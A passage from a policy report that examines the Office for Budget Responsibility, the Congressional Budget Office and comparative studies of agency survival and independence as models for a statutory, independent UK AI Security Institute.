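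Congress would also have to decide who sets the testing office's priorities. Committees request much of CBO's work. If a testing office worked the same way, a majority that wanted to please the AI industry could keep the testers busy with questions that posed no risk to the industry. The law could let the senior members of either party request a test, and let the director start one without a request. A majority could still cut the office's budget, and a new office would not have the allies CBO has gained over fifty years.

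Security might be the most expensive problem. In autumn 2025 CBO learned that someone had gained unauthorised access to some of its emails. It expected to commit more than $7.1 million to cybersecurity in fiscal 2026, nearly a tenth of its budget. A congressional AI tester would hold details of unfixed weaknesses and perhaps ways to defeat a model's safeguards. Foreign spies and criminals would want these far more than a draft cost estimate, and developers would be right to ask how well the tester could protect this information before sharing anything.

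## The Office for Budget Responsibility as a template

Britain's budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), works much more closely with ministers than the CBO works with presidents. It forecasts the economy and the public finances, and the chancellor, who runs the Treasury, uses its figures as the government's own. As a non-departmental public body, it is legally separate from the Treasury. A law for AISI could borrow from the OBR more directly than from any American body.

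### Why a chancellor gave up the forecast

Before 2010 the chancellor was responsible for both the budget and the forecast behind it. A slightly higher growth forecast raises projected tax revenue, so a chancellor can promise more spending without seeming to break the government's borrowing rules. In *The OBR*, a paper for the Resolution Foundation think tank, Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) note that critics suspected the Treasury of choosing the result it wanted and adjusting the forecast to fit. In 2005, for example, the Treasury moved the start of the economic cycle back two years, which made it easier for the chancellor, Gordon Brown, to meet his borrowing rule. According to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, the main reason for taking the forecast away from ministers was to avoid "politically motivated wishful thinking".

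George Osborne set up an interim Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) within days of becoming chancellor in May 2010. It was part of the Treasury and borrowed most of its staff from there, according to City AM's *MPs warn over Osborne watchdog*. In June its chair, Sir Alan Budd, rushed out job forecasts shortly before Prime Minister's Questions, where they helped David Cameron answer the opposition. MPs on the Treasury Committee wanted a law giving the office legal personality, its own staff and a clear remit (Taxation's *OBR autonomy essential say MPs* (2010)). Parliament passed one, and the OBR became a statutory body in April 2011.

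### The 2011 Act

The OBR's main duty is to "examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances". Under section 5 of the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, it has "complete discretion" over how it does this, but must act "objectively, transparently and impartially". It must take account of the government's policies and may not consider what alternative policies would do. It can therefore estimate the cost of a tax cut but not argue for a different one. The CBO also avoids recommendations, but by habit rather than because the law requires it. The OBR must explain the main assumptions and risks in each report.

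The Act gives the OBR a right to any government information it reasonably needs. It can also require officials to explain that information.

The chancellor chooses the three people who lead the office, but the Treasury Committee must consent to each appointment and to any dismissal. According to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), Osborne included this veto because he wanted "absolutely no doubt that this is an independent body". The governing party usually holds most of the committee's seats, which weakens the veto. Labour currently has seven of the eleven. However, MPs elect the committee's members, so a chancellor cannot simply fill it with allies.

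The OBR has a budget of £6.372 million a year from 2025–26 to 2027–28, according to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). Like AISI's settlement, it does not rise with inflation. Laura van Geest, a former head of the Dutch forecasting bureau, recommended multi-year funding in the latest outside review, which she completed in 2025. The Act requires such a review at least every five years. The Institute for Government points out that only Parliament can abolish the OBR.

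### Dependence on the Treasury

The OBR negotiates its budget as part of the Treasury's allocation, so it has to ask for money from the department whose plans it judges. Curtice and colleagues compared it with 34 similar bodies in richer countries and found that only four others had to bargain for money like an ordinary department. None of those four produces official forecasts. The Belgian and Dutch bodies, which do produce them, have about two and three times the OBR's staff respectively, for much smaller economies. The OBR also uses the Treasury's computer network and buys payroll, accounting and personnel services from it.

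The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) depends even more on officials elsewhere to make its forecasts, as its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) explains. OBR staff first forecast things such as wages, inflation and interest rates. They send these figures to the departments that run individual taxes and benefits, whose officials estimate what each will raise or cost. The OBR questions the officials about their estimates and any change of method, and asks for new estimates as the economic forecast develops. Its three leaders then take responsibility for the result.

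This arrangement failed in March 2024. HM Treasury's *Government response to the OBR review of the March 2024 DEL forecast* shows that the Treasury had estimated that departments would overspend by £9.5 billion even after using the government's reserve. The OBR had a legal right to this estimate but did not know it existed when it made its forecast, so it could not ask for it. It later concluded that it would have reached a materially different judgement if it had known.

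Ministers have also tried to influence the wording of the OBR's forecasts. They are allowed to ask for factual corrections, but the Treasury Committee found that Danny Alexander, a Treasury minister, went further in 2014 (Civil Service World's *Treasury criticised by MPs*). The OBR's leaders now state in each annual report whether anyone in government has pressed them to change their analysis, and in 2026 they reported no such pressure. AISI's directors could adopt this practice immediately, and MPs would notice if a report left the statement out.

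### The mini-budget

On 23 September 2022 a new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced £45 billion a year of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR had sent him a draft forecast on his first day and offered to update it. The OBR's *Information on preparatory work for the mini budget* shows that the draft predicted a year-long recession and average borrowing £21.8 billion a year higher than in the previous forecast, before counting any of Kwarteng's tax cuts.

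The pound fell to a record low against the dollar within days, and government bond prices dropped sharply. Pension funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further, until the Bank of England started buying bonds. Kwarteng lost his job three weeks after the announcement, and his successor reversed most of the tax cuts. The prime minister, Liz Truss, soon resigned.

The missing forecast was only one cause. Investors also disliked the tax cuts themselves, interest rates were rising around the world, and researchers at the Bank later attributed at least half of the fall in bond prices to forced selling. But the episode made it much riskier for a chancellor to bypass the OBR. Curtice and colleagues cite research suggesting that effective borrowing rules with an independent monitor reduce a government's interest rate by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points. A reduction of that size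 across all of Britain's debt would save £37–55 billion a year. This is probably an overestimate, because countries that set up such monitors may be more careful with money anyway, but even a small fraction of it would cover the OBR's budget many times over.

AISI does not have similar backing from financial markets. If a minister signed a contract for an AI system that AISI had not tested, the government would face no immediate market reaction.

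### Reporting without an invitation

Labour won the 2024 election promising to prevent another mini-budget. Under the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024*, the Treasury must ask for an OBR report before a minister announces "fiscally significant" measures to the House of Commons. If the Treasury does not ask, the OBR must prepare a report anyway, according to the official *Explanatory Note*. It must also tell the Treasury Committee and publish the cost of each measure as soon as it reasonably can (Ross Martin's *The Budget Responsibility Bill*).

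RegFollower, a tax news site, puts the threshold at 1% of GDP in any year of the forecast, or roughly £30 billion. Smaller measures count together toward it, so a chancellor cannot avoid a report by splitting up a package. Emergency measures that last less than two years are exempt, but the OBR can dispute the Treasury's claim that a measure qualifies.

Kwarteng's tax cuts would easily have exceeded this threshold. Under the Act, he could not have kept the OBR's estimates from the public for long. He could still have announced the cuts, though, and investors might have sold their bonds before the OBR finished its work.

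Governments can also reduce the OBR's duties. During 2025–26 ministers had the 2011 Act amended so that the OBR judges the government against its borrowing rules once a year instead of twice. This was reasonable because the chancellor wanted to make major tax and spending decisions only once a year, and the OBR still publishes two forecasts. The Treasury also writes the borrowing rules, in the Charter for Budget Responsibility, and several chancellors have changed them.

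### The forecast that came out early

The OBR's accidental early release of its Budget forecast on 26 November 2025 did more damage than any minister had. Holyrood's *OBR calls in cyber expert over leaked budget analysis* reported that journalists could open the forecast from 11:40am, before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had begun her speech. The OBR normally publishes when the speech ends. Staff had put the document on the OBR's website in advance without proper protection, and people guessed its address from those of earlier forecasts.

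The OBR's non-executive members, who oversee the office, worked with a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre to investigate how people had gained early access to the forecast. Within five days they reported that it was the "worst failure in the 15-year history of the OBR" (Westminster Brief's *OBR*). The chair, Richard Hughes, resigned the same day, early in a second five-year term. A longer inquiry found many more successful attempts at early access but no sign that anyone at the OBR had released the forecast deliberately.

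The Treasury published the next forecast for the OBR on GOV.UK, the main government website. The OBR will keep using that site for sensitive reports because it is more secure. The office's founders had thought a separate website was important for its independence. The change may well be right for a small organisation that cannot afford strong security, but it gives the government one more way to delay a forecast.

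Replacing Hughes took more than seven months. The Treasury did not open applications until 20 February 2026, and Reeves nominated Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, in June (Civil Service World's *Imperial College professor nominated by Reeves as next OBR chair* (2026)). The Treasury Committee questioned Haskel on 15 July and consented to his appointment the next day. In *Appointment of Professor Jonathan Haskel as Chair* (2026), the committee rebuked the Treasury for leaving it so little time and warned that future committees need not hurry. MPs can block a bad candidate but cannot make a chancellor nominate anyone. The OBR kept working because its two other leaders shared the chair's job during the vacancy.

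Curtice and colleagues suggest hiring a chief executive to run the office so that its leaders can concentrate on forecasts. They would also add members to the leadership, since similar bodies run by committees have six members on average. Ideally, they would have Parliament set the budget.

### How accurate the forecasts are

The 2011 Act requires the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to assess the accuracy of its forecasts at least once a year. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares its forecasts for 2024 with what happened and with the average of outside forecasts.

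| | Actual | OBR, one year ahead | Others, one year ahead | OBR, two years ahead | Others, two years ahead | OBR, five years ahead | Others, five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2024 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Inflation, 2024 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Borrowing, 2024–25 (share of GDP) | 5.2% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 3.1% |

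The OBR's forecasts were more accurate than the others in four of these nine comparisons and less accurate in five. Its best result against them was on borrowing five years ahead, but this was partly luck, because its large errors on spending and tax cancelled out.

The government borrowed £152 billion in 2024–25, £65 billion more than the OBR had forecast a year earlier. Inflation and interest rates stayed higher than the OBR expected, and a new government raised spending in autumn 2024. The OBR has to base its forecasts on existing policy, so it could not have allowed for that decision. This rule keeps the OBR out of political arguments but makes some of its forecasts less accurate.

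One year is a small sample, but the longer record looks similar. The OBR's 2025 evaluation, quoted by the financial news service MNI, found that since 2010 the OBR's forecasts had been too pessimistic about the near term and too optimistic about later years, as had those of outside forecasters. A government answer on Parallel Parliament says the OBR's forecasts of growth and borrowing have typically been more accurate than the Treasury's old ones, although the two faced different economic shocks.

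Taking the forecast away from the chancellor seems to have removed one source of optimism, but not the optimism that forecasters share. An independent AISI could have the same problem, since testers everywhere may miss the same danger if they use similar methods.

### The complaint that it has a veto

*A democratic fiscal framework* (Caddick, 2025), published by the left-leaning think tank the New Economics Foundation, argues that the OBR has an "effective veto" over how much the government spends and proposes replacing it with an Office for Fiscal Transparency. A small change in a forecast can cost a chancellor billions of pounds of planned spending, but only because the chancellor has promised to keep a borrowing rule, which the chancellor can change.

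In September 2026 the Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* rejected calls for fundamental reform of the OBR and told politicians not to blame it for hard decisions. But the committee asked for an additional ten-year forecast, which could show the benefits of long-term investment.

The objection would apply to AISI if ministers promised never to use a model that failed its tests. A borderline judgement by its staff could then cancel a large contract. Ministers could avoid this by keeping the decision about acceptable risk for themselves.

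### A version for AISI

Most of the OBR's rules could go into an Act for AISI with modest changes.

| Rule for the OBR | Version for AISI | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Examine and report on the public finances | Examine and report on the dangerous capabilities of advanced AI models and the strength of their safeguards | Yes |
| Complete discretion, used objectively, transparently and impartially | The same, for the choice of models, methods and conclusions | Yes, but AISI could withhold details that would help attackers |
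| No analysis of alternative policies | No view on whether a company should release a model | Mostly, but AISI would still suggest how to fix weaknesses |
| Explain assumptions and risks | Explain how long testers had, which safeguards were on and what they could not test | Yes |
| Right to government information | Right to departments' records on AI systems and to relevant intelligence | Yes, for staff with security clearance |
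| MPs' consent to appointments and dismissals | The same, for AISI's chair and director | Yes |
| Budget set for three years | Budget set for at least three years, separately from the host's | Yes |
| Outside review every five years | Outside review every two years, with access to secret results | Yes |
| Two forecasts a year | A report on trends each year, and one on each major model | Only the yearly report |
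| Report unasked on large tax and spending measures | Report unasked when a department adopts an untested model for an important service | Partly |
| Evidence that the government already holds | Models that private companies hold, mostly abroad | No |

The duty would be easy to write, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave AISI the task of "examining, evaluating, and testing new types of AI" in 2023. Complete discretion is more contentious because it would let AISI, for example, return to testing for bias, a priority that elected ministers dropped in 2025. A compromise could follow the 2011 Act, which requires the OBR to take account of government policy but does not require it to follow instructions. A similar rule could require AISI to consider ministers' published priorities and explain any large departure from them.

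AISI's right to information should be stronger than the OBR's. After the failure of March 2024, it would be unwise to rely on AISI asking the right question. Departments should have to tell AISI about serious AI failures and any advanced model they plan to use for important work.

The appointment rule also needs a deadline. An Act could give the prime minister three months to nominate a new chair or director, and require the deputy to take over in the meantime. The dismissal rule would probably help AISI more, because its leaders could now lose their posts within days. It would not stop a determined government with a loyal majority on the committee from removing them, but the government would have to explain itself to MPs from other parties.

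The OBR publishes its reports and presents them to Parliament under section 8 of the 2011 Act, and ministers have no power to hold them back. AISI would need the same right, with much better security than the OBR had in 2025. When a Budget forecast comes out early, it disrupts a speech and moves markets for a few hours, but releasing a report on a weakness before it is fixed could help someone attack a hospital. AISI could publish through GOV.UK, as the OBR now does, if the law set the release time and barred anyone in government from changing it.

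The OBR's timetable is harder for AISI to copy. The chancellor gives the OBR at least ten weeks' notice of a Budget, under a written agreement with the Treasury and two other departments. AISI could ask developers to promise a similar period for testing. But developers can launch a model without AISI, whereas a chancellor needs the OBR's forecast to present a credible Budget, so a developer worried about a competitor might offer a few days or no time at all.

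The 2011 Act also contains nothing that would help AISI get access to models. The OBR studies taxes and spending, so a right to government information covers most of what it needs. If AISI had held the same right in September 2026, it would still have lost access to new American models for 17 days. It would need a separate power to demand access to models, which is closer to a regulator's power than to anything the OBR has.

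Outsiders would also find it harder to check AISI than the OBR. Dozens of banks, universities and think tanks forecast the British economy, mostly from public data, and would soon notice if the OBR began to favour the government. Hardly anyone outside AISI can test an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. AISI would therefore need more frequent reviews than the OBR, by people who can repeat some of its tests. Van Geest told the Treasury Committee in May 2026 that a body like the OBR must be independent and "also seem impartial", and AISI would have fewer ways to prove its impartiality.

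### Who has proposed it

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan to model AISI on the OBR. Lord Tarassenko's unsuccessful bill for an independent AISI came fairly close. The Treasury Committee said in September that the argument for its veto "might apply to other independent bodies with government-appointed chairs", but did not name any.

The interim OBR spent less than a year inside the Treasury before Parliament established it in law. AISI has gone three years without a law of its own, and ministers have begun to copy its informal design. In June 2026 they launched an institute to study how AI affects the economy. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* says the institute follows AISI's model and will publish "selected analysis externally where it supports open debate". If a chancellor could select which OBR forecasts to publish, the public might see different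 forecasts.

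## What comparative studies of agencies show

The National Transportation Safety Board, the Congressional Budget Office and the Office for Budget Responsibility have all lasted, but these three cases alone cannot show whether legal protections were the reason. A body that had the same protections and closed would be easy to overlook. Political scientists have tried to address this problem by comparing large numbers of agencies, including ones that closed. None of those agencies tests AI, and the studies measure survival and political interference much better than candour.

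### How long American agencies last

The best-known early study is Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, which found that only 27 of 421 federal agencies had closed. But Kaufman took the agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, and so missed any that opened and closed in between. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this by following 426 agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997, using an official government directory. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had gone, or 59%. (Lewis gives the figure as 62%, which does not match his own counts.)

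Lewis treated an agency as closed if it lost all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone did not count, so he would not have treated either renaming of the US centre as a closure.

An agency's risk of closure in any year was about two-thirds higher if the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it opened. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when control was divided. Agencies with a basis in statute had about half the risk of those the executive created alone.

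On these figures, the US centre has already survived a dangerous period. A Democratic administration created it without a statute, and Republicans have held the presidency and both chambers of Congress since January 2025. Divided government returns in January 2027, but this may help the centre less than it helps most agencies, because the commerce secretary can close it without a congressional vote.

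Two years later, Lewis used nearly the same data to study which protections mattered in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004). His model estimates the logarithm of an agency's lifespan, so a feature with coefficient b multiplies the typical lifespan by eᵇ, all else equal. His coefficients give the following results.

| Feature | Share of agencies with it | Typical lifespan multiplied by |
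|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | 42% | 1.6 |
| Exemption from normal White House budget review | 9% | 4.1 |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 14% | 1.5 |
| Limits on members from one party | 5% | 3.2 |
| Board or commission at the top | – | 0.5 |

Agencies that had a board but no fixed terms or party limits for its members tended to be shorter-lived, perhaps because boards are slow and make easy targets. Agencies with all three features lasted nearly two and a half times as long as those with none.

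Some of these results are weak evidence. The result for fixed terms passes only a loose statistical test, and Lewis did not measure for-cause protection separately. The figure for budget review is probably too high, because Lewis knew which agencies were exempt but not when they became exempt. An agency that lasts forty years has more chances to become exempt than one that closes after three.

Lewis also left out research institutions, which in some ways resemble a testing body more than the regulators and bureaus in the data do.

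Survival is a crude measure because an agency can survive without doing its job. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which is on Lewis's list of agencies with special budget rights, could not decide a case for five years, yet it would have counted as surviving throughout if the data had run to 2022. A testing body that kept its staff but stopped publishing would also count as a success.

Uneventful early years do not mean that an agency is safe. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk of closure does not simply fall as an agency ages, contrary to an old belief. In their model, politicians close an agency only after they have learned what it does. Closing an agency also costs money, so Carpenter and Lewis predicted fewer closures when the deficit was high, and Lewis reports that the data supported this. A shortage of money may seldom be the real reason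 for closing an agency, though it is often the official one.

### Closures under ministers

These American results depend on a Congress that can block the president. A British government usually controls Parliament, which should make insulation weaker. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James and colleagues, 2015) studied Britain's executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had set up. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and replacement agencies performed no better than their predecessors. Agencies that relied less on public grants were somewhat safer, which is modest evidence for a levy.

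Official targets may be a poor measure of how well an agency works, so the finding on performance is less damning than it sounds. The sample also can't show the value of an Act of Parliament, because executive agencies do not need one. If AISI became an executive agency, good work would do little to protect it from a new minister who wanted to make a mark.

A Norwegian thesis, *The Politics of Structural Reform*, followed 142 agencies from 1980 to 2014 and also found a much higher risk of closure after a change of government. Norway often has coalition or minority governments, so the need to satisfy several parties does not seem to prevent this. However, the thesis is exploratory, and its sample of 142 agencies includes few closures.

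All of these counts depend on how closure is defined. Libgober (2020) considers this the main difficulty in the debate, since an agency can cease to exist legally while its former staff carry on the same work elsewhere. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), who studied British agencies, also distinguish the end of an agency from the end of its policy. Public Health England, for example, closed as an agency in 2021, but part of its work continued. For a testing body, the end of the agency should probably count as a closure even if every task is reassigned, because a reorganisation can scatter the specialists.

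### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is the freedom the law grants an agency, as distinct from actual independence, which is how freely it behaves. In *What Makes an Agency Independent*, Selin (2013) measured formal independence for 321 American agencies, using 50 features of their structure. Each agency received one score for legal limits on who may lead it and how a president can remove its leaders. It received a second for limits on outsiders' power to review its decisions, for example through the White House budget office or the annual spending bills. An average agency scores about 0 on each.

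| Agency | Limits on choosing leaders | Limits on reviewing decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 1.87 | 3.82 |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | −0.72 | 4.03 |
| National Transportation Safety Board | 0.89 | 2.77 |
| Chemical Safety Board | 0.24 | 1.78 |
| US Agency for International Development | 2.15 | −0.27 |
| NIST | 0.19 | −0.15 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | −0.71 | −0.26 |

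The scores are estimates with wide margins, so small gaps mean nothing. NIST comes out as an ordinary agency on both.

Selin then checked the scores of 86 agencies against a 2007–08 survey in which nearly 2,400 federal executives rated the White House's influence over their agency's policy from 0 (none) to 4 (a great deal). Executives at agencies with strong limits on review reported less White House influence. Selin's estimates imply that NIST's rating for White House influence would be about 0.8 points lower if it had the NTSB's score on review. Limits on choosing leaders made no measurable difference.

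A director's tenure may still matter. Selin points out that a president who can install a loyal director has no need to interfere, so staff may report little interference in the agencies that the president controls best. The survey also had a response rate of only 33% and took place under a single president.

Later events cast doubt on both scores. The US Agency for International Development scored higher than the Federal Reserve on limits to choosing leaders, possibly because the measure treats exemptions from civil service rules as a sign of independence, but the Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had the highest score on review, yet Russell Vought, as its acting director, nearly left it without funding. The bureau's low score on leadership is weak evidence that the measure anticipated this, because the score does not seem to reflect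 that in 2013 the director could still be fired only for cause.

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free*, compared the two kinds of independence directly, for 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries. They scored formal independence from the regulators' statutes, with weights from their study of 175 regulators worldwide, *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*. To measure the actual kind, they traced the careers of 321 chief executives and combined two figures:

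- turnover = 1 / average number of years that a chief executive stays
- vulnerability = changes of government followed by a new chief executive within six months / all changes of government

A regulator that had five heads in 20 years would have a turnover of 0.25. If two of the country's six changes of government were soon followed by a new head, its vulnerability would be 0.33. The sample averages were 0.19 for turnover and 0.09 for vulnerability, so a typical regulator changed its head about every five years, and a change of government was seldom soon followed by a new head.

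The heads of regulators with more legal independence stayed in office longer, and fewer of them left after elections, but the effect was modest. Raising formal independence by one standard deviation, a fairly large change, raised actual independence by about 0.2 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. Improving the rule of law by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between Spain and Britain, raised it by about 0.5. Regulators were also more independent in practice in countries where more parties or institutions had to agree before the government could act.

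Even the modest effect depends on the statistical model. Without adjusting for differences between countries, the correlation between formal and actual independence was almost zero (0.03). The result also weakened when Hanretty and Koop counted replacements within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six. A head who stays for many years may be obedient rather than independent, although Hanretty and Koop looked into the longest-serving heads and found little sign of this.

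Of the political replacements identified, by far the most common kind was a government's refusal to reappoint someone whose term had ended. In Portugal, for example, the head of the competition authority lost the post after rows with ministers over action against former state-owned utilities. Outright dismissals were rare. These findings support giving a testing body's director a single long, non-renewable term. They also suggest that for-cause protection, the subject of so much American litigation, guards against the less common threat, at least in Western Europe.

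### What central banks add

Hanretty and Koop borrowed both measures from research on central banks. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared inflation with the legal independence of central banks in up to 72 countries. Among rich countries, those with more legally independent central banks had lower inflation. Among developing countries, legal independence predicted very little, but those that changed central bank governors more often had higher inflation.

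Some of the link between inflation and turnover among central bank governors may arise because governments sometimes dismiss a governor after prices have risen. Even so, a record of who left a testing body, when and after which report may be a better guide to its independence than its founding law, particularly where politicians often ignore such laws.

### Fiscal councils and optimistic forecasts

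None of these studies of agencies looks at whether independence makes a body's work more honest. Research on fiscal councils, the OBR's counterparts in other countries, comes closer because anyone can compare a budget forecast with what happened later.

Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger (2013) found that European governments' own budget forecasts were too optimistic, especially in euro countries already over the European Union's deficit limit. Those governments kept predicting a rapid improvement that did not come. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution provided the forecasts.

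In 2014 two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Xavier Debrun and Tidiane Kinda, published a dataset of fiscal councils around the world. They found that several features of councils were associated with sounder budgets and more accurate forecasts: freedom from political interference in daily operations, a role in producing or publicly assessing forecasts, a strong presence in public debate, and an explicit mandate to check whether the government kept to its own fiscal rules. A 2019 study by Roel Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, using an updated version of the dataset, again found that forecasts were more accurate and less optimistic where a council existed.

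The timing of the councils weakens this evidence. Many opened after the financial crisis, when forecasters had recently learned to be more pessimistic and economies were starting to recover, so forecasts might have become less optimistic without any council. Governments that were already careful may also have created the better councils.

The features still apply quite well to AI testing bodies. A body that runs its own tests resembles a council that makes its own forecasts, and it is in a stronger position than a body that only comments on developers' results. The finding about public debate is awkward for the US centre, which has hardly taken part in any such debate about American models since June 2026.

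### The selection problem

Legislators may give legal protection mostly to bodies that already have strong support and would have lasted without it.

In a hypothetical group of 100 new agencies, 50 are popular and 50 are not. The popular ones have an 80% chance of surviving and the others 40%, whether or not they have a statute. Congress gives a statute to 40 of the popular agencies and 10 of the unpopular ones.

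| | Popular | Unpopular | Expected survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a statute | 40 | 10 | 32 + 4 = 36 | 72% |
| Without a statute | 10 | 40 | 8 + 16 = 24 | 48% |

Lewis's simulations suggest that a statute raises an agency's chance of surviving fifty years by 20 to 30 percentage points. Selection could produce this whole result, since it can make statutory agencies appear 24 points safer even if the statutes have no effect.

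Lewis's results held up when he adjusted for what each agency did, whether it was temporary, whether it had its own line in the budget and whether government was divided when the agency began. But he had no measure of how much support an agency had among the people it served, which he acknowledged would have been ideal.

The Regulatory Review's *An Empirical Analysis of the Establishment of Independent Agencies* (2017) found that Congress was less likely to protect agency heads from removal when the president was popular, and more likely to create independent agencies when a large Senate majority opposed the president. Protection therefore depends partly on politics at the time. The study has a selection problem because it covers only agencies that still exist.

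The other studies deal with selection less fully. Hanretty and Koop adjusted for differences between countries but not for how much support each regulator had. Selin adjusted for an agency's size, its ideology and the number of congressional committees overseeing it. In the 1990s, the economist Adam Posen made a similar objection to the research on central banks. He argued that countries whose financial industry strongly opposes inflation tend to get both an independent central bank and stable prices.

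The fiscal councils partly avoid this problem. From 2013, European law required euro countries to base their budgets on forecasts that an independent body had produced or endorsed, so some governments had to accept a council they might not have chosen, though they still decided how strong to make it. *Trump v. Slaughter* may eventually provide a cleaner test in the United States, because the ruling cast doubt on for-cause protection at many commissions at once, whether or not they were popular. Researchers could compare how those commissions behaved before and after June 2026.

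### Comparing AI safety institutes

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, is an early comparison of the testing bodies themselves. It covers the British, American and Japanese institutes and describes all three as technical government bodies without regulatory powers. Because none of them had such powers, the comparison cannot show what difference those powers would make. It also predates both renamings of the US centre, the halt to its reports and AISI's move to the prime minister's office.

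Even counting the institutes in other countries, there are only about ten government AI testing bodies, far too few for statistics. If a body's legal basis, host, funding, leadership and control over publication can each be strong or weak, there are 32 possible combinations, and most would have no example.

The cases also affect one another. AISI and the US centre have tested models together, and AISI briefly lost access to new American models at the White House's request. A poor year for AISI might therefore reflect American politics more than British law. AISI also has far more money than the US centre, so it would probably publish more whatever its legal form.

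Researchers could start collecting better data while the institutes are young. They could record director turnover, as Hanretty and Koop did, and the share of major model releases that each institute reported on publicly within 30 days. The US centre would already stand out on director turnover.
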